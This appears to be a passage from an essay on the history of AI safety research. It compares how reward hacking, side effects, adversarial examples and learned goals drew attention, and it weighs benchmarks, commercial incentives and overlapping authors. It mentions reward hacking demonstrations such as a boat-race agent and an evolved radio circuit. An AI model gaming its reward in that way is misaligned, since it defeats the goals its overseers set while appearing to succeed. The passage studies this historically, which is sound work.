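Reward hacking shows that a demonstration may not be enough. OpenAI published its boat race demonstration within six months of the 2016 paper, but companies began measuring the problem on a large scale only years later. DeepMind's researchers worked on side effects from 2017 to 2020 using only invented examples, such as vases and conveyor belts. This is the best evidence in the comparison that restating a problem can sustain research without a demonstration, though only a few people took part.

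### Benchmarks, products and hindsight

Some problems are easier to turn into a contest. To study adversarial examples, a student needs a public set of images, a trained network and a formula that limits how much an image can be changed. The result is a single percentage that another student can try to beat. Researchers on side effects had no such standard score, and had still not agreed on a baseline four years after the 2016 paper. A difference in the number of papers on the two topics may therefore reflect how easy it is to publish on each.

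Differences in commercial value support the same conclusion. Companies were already selling image and speech recognition when researchers found ways to fool these systems, and RLHF helped make chatbots worth paying for. Few customers in 2019 would have paid for protection against goals that arise in training.

The 2013 experiment also benefited from its timing. Image classifiers had only just become good enough for a silly mistake to be surprising, and deep learning was drawing in thousands of new researchers. Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers had studied attacks on spam filters and malware detectors for years before 2013, with real attackers to learn from, but that most of the later work on small changes to images developed without close connections to this earlier research.

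The cases are also not independent. Christiano helped write the 2016 paper, helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest and commented on the 2019 paper about learned goals. Schulman and Steinhardt later joined Hendrycks and Carlini in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), an agenda that lists robustness first among its four problems. By then the experimental and conceptual lines of work shared some authors, so it is hard to say which line persuaded a given laboratory.

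Finally, these cases are famous, and choosing famous cases leaves out warnings that nobody followed up. Bird and Layzell's radio circuit clearly demonstrated reward hacking, yet it remained mostly an anecdote for fourteen years. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to arms restated existing ideas, and Etzioni was still waiting for the research it called for when "Concrete Problems" came out.
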